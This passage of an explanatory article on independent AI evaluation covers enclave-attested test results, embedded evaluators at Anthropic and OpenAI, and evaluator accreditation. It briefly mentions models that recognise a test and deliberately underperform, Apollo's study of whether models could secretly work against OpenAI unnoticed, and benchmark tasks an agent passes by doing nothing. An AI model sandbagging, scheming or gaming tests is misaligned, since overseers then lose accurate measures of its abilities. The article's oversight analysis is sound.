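2. The enclave starts up from a published software image and creates two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the enclave holds the private key that decrypts it.
3. The chip measures the software and signs a statement containing that measurement and the public key. The developer and the auditor check the signature, which confirms that they are dealing with the agreed software on genuine hardware.
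4. The developer encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts the code and questions. Both send them to the enclave, and neither sees the other's material.
5. The enclave computes a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one.
6. The enclave runs the test in an isolated compartment and produces a single overall result.
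7. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

A customer can later use the model in another enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. This proves to the customer that each reply came from the model that was tested. An ordinary report can't rule out that the company tested one version and sold another.

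The signed statement proves that a particular test, run on a particular model, gave a particular result, but not that the test was any good. The enclave would hash the faulty answer key along with everything else, and the chip would sign the misleading score of 55%. It would also sign a low score caused by weak prompts, or by a model that recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Only the auditor and the regulator have seen the questions, so the soundness of the test depends on how carefully they checked them before the run.

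The public log could help readers detect selective reporting. If the developer has no copy of the questions, it can run the test only in the enclave, so testing ten variants would leave ten entries with different hashes. Readers could count these entries if the enclave logged every run.

The prototype is still far from able to test a leading model. Schnabl and colleagues ran three benchmarks on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they compressed to fit the enclave's memory. In the enclave, it produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. At that speed, a FrontierMath attempt of 660,000 tokens would take over four days. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics chip. (The paper's figure of 21.7 times matches its costs for an ordinary processor without an enclave.) Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics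 chips with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times.

The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally capable. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed version on the graphics chip scored 58.9%. If a model had to score below 55% to be cleared, the enclave would have certified a result that cleared the compressed model, even though the full version would have failed.

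Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, in this case Amazon. Researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave, and Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks through memory and malicious interrupts. Running the test on hardware from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, but a single broken enclave could then leak the model or the questions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

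Automated proofs can't cover interviews, internal decisions or tests that people have to run. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. These evaluators could in principle check all four claims. They might see test logs left out of a report, read the model's transcripts, examine the answer key and ask staff why they drew a conclusion.

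The agreements so far differ considerably. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms that the evaluator Apollo Research announced in November.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess the risks and publish the results | Review the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
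| Access | For six people, company computers, office space and about as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | More limited | For six people over four months, selected models, training data, records and monitoring systems |
| Publication | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Needs Anthropic's approval | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

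METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, but these limits probably matter little for judging a test. METR can challenge a redaction publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

SecureBio is in a more awkward position. Its principles forbid developers to redact results to hide bad ones, but a company that can refuse to approve publication can hide them without redacting anything. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. Until then, readers can't infer much if SecureBio doesn't publish results.

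OpenAI also gave access to METR and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to see what they miss. Of these projects, this one most directly checks whether a developer's evaluations are sound.

The evaluators' access falls short of what Altman promised. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the scheme doesn't give them the access an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that evaluators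 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee mentions nine unpublished scores from other variants of a model. Apollo can report the scores if it can find them in the test records. Otherwise it needs OpenAI's confirmation, though it can tell readers if OpenAI declines.

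Employees may also hesitate to talk. Shortly before signing the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and evaluators can't easily measure what employees withhold out of fear.

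It is too early to judge the results. Apollo's full findings probably won't appear before spring 2027, and METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from a separate project, as ETV Bharat notes. That project still gives some idea of what access can add. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 reported that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated 1.9 and attributes the difference to data from unreleased models. The gap is well within METR's margin of error, so in this case the extra access roughly confirmed the public figure.

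### Who pays, who chooses and how long they have

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. The first evaluator it named was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly and which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but it has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the company. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have any other significant business with the companies they assess.

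METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But companies have given it access and free use of their models, and it still depends on their goodwill for that access.

One proposal is for developers to pay into a common fund, which would make an evaluator less afraid of losing one client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by bringing the founding members together and providing the first money. But the forum belongs to the developers, so someone else should decide who gets the money and which company they examine. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

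Deadlines limit what even a fully independent evaluator can find. SecureBio had about three weeks, or roughly 15 working days, with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less for a badly designed test, which nobody can exploit in the same way.

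Few people can do this work. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Six people can't examine everything, but they could check one important claim thoroughly, and their report would be more useful if it listed the claims they hadn't checked. METR is also working inside OpenAI and has investigated incidents at both companies. If its methods miss a type of problem, several supposedly independent assessments will miss it too.

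### Should someone accredit evaluators now?

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several grades and separate endorsements for specialties. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

The argument for accrediting evaluators soon is that companies are already choosing evaluators and citing their findings. Without accreditation, a policymaker can't easily tell an expert team from a consultancy friendly to the company. Illinois's audits will increase demand for auditors in 2028, and a credible accreditation programme takes time to set up. If nobody starts until the science is settled, the practices that companies and evaluators have agreed among themselves may be hard to change.

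Sceptics can reply that an accreditor needs to know what good work looks like. In its outline for a general standard on AI testing, NIST doesn't expect to prescribe particular methods, because they are changing so quickly. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, find that few existing resources for evaluating AI come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice. An accreditor who doesn't know what good work looks like might check only that evaluators follow familiar procedures, which would discourage better methods and make weak results look more authoritative.

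An evaluator's good reputation does not guarantee that its tests are good. In February 2025 the US government's AI institute chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Scale had helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark whose physics section contained errors that Ansari and colleagues later corrected. Accreditation based on credentials would probably not have caught those errors.

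The sceptics' argument is strong against accrediting methods but much weaker against accrediting evaluators' independence, security and basic competence. Experts already agree that auditors' pay shouldn't depend on their findings and that auditors should be able to calculate a confidence interval. An accreditor could also test practical skill by giving each applicant a benchmark with planted faults, such as 30 wrong answers in the key and a task that an agent can pass by doing nothing, and counting how many the applicant finds. To compare skill at elicitation, it could have several applicants test the same model. An applicant who got a far lower score from the model than the others did would have missed something, even if nobody knew the highest score the model could reach.

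Accreditation of evaluators should be narrow and temporary. A certificate could state that a team is competent to run automated biology benchmarks, for example, and expire after a year or two. It shouldn't state that the team can judge whether a model is safe, because no accreditor yet has a reliable way to test that ability.
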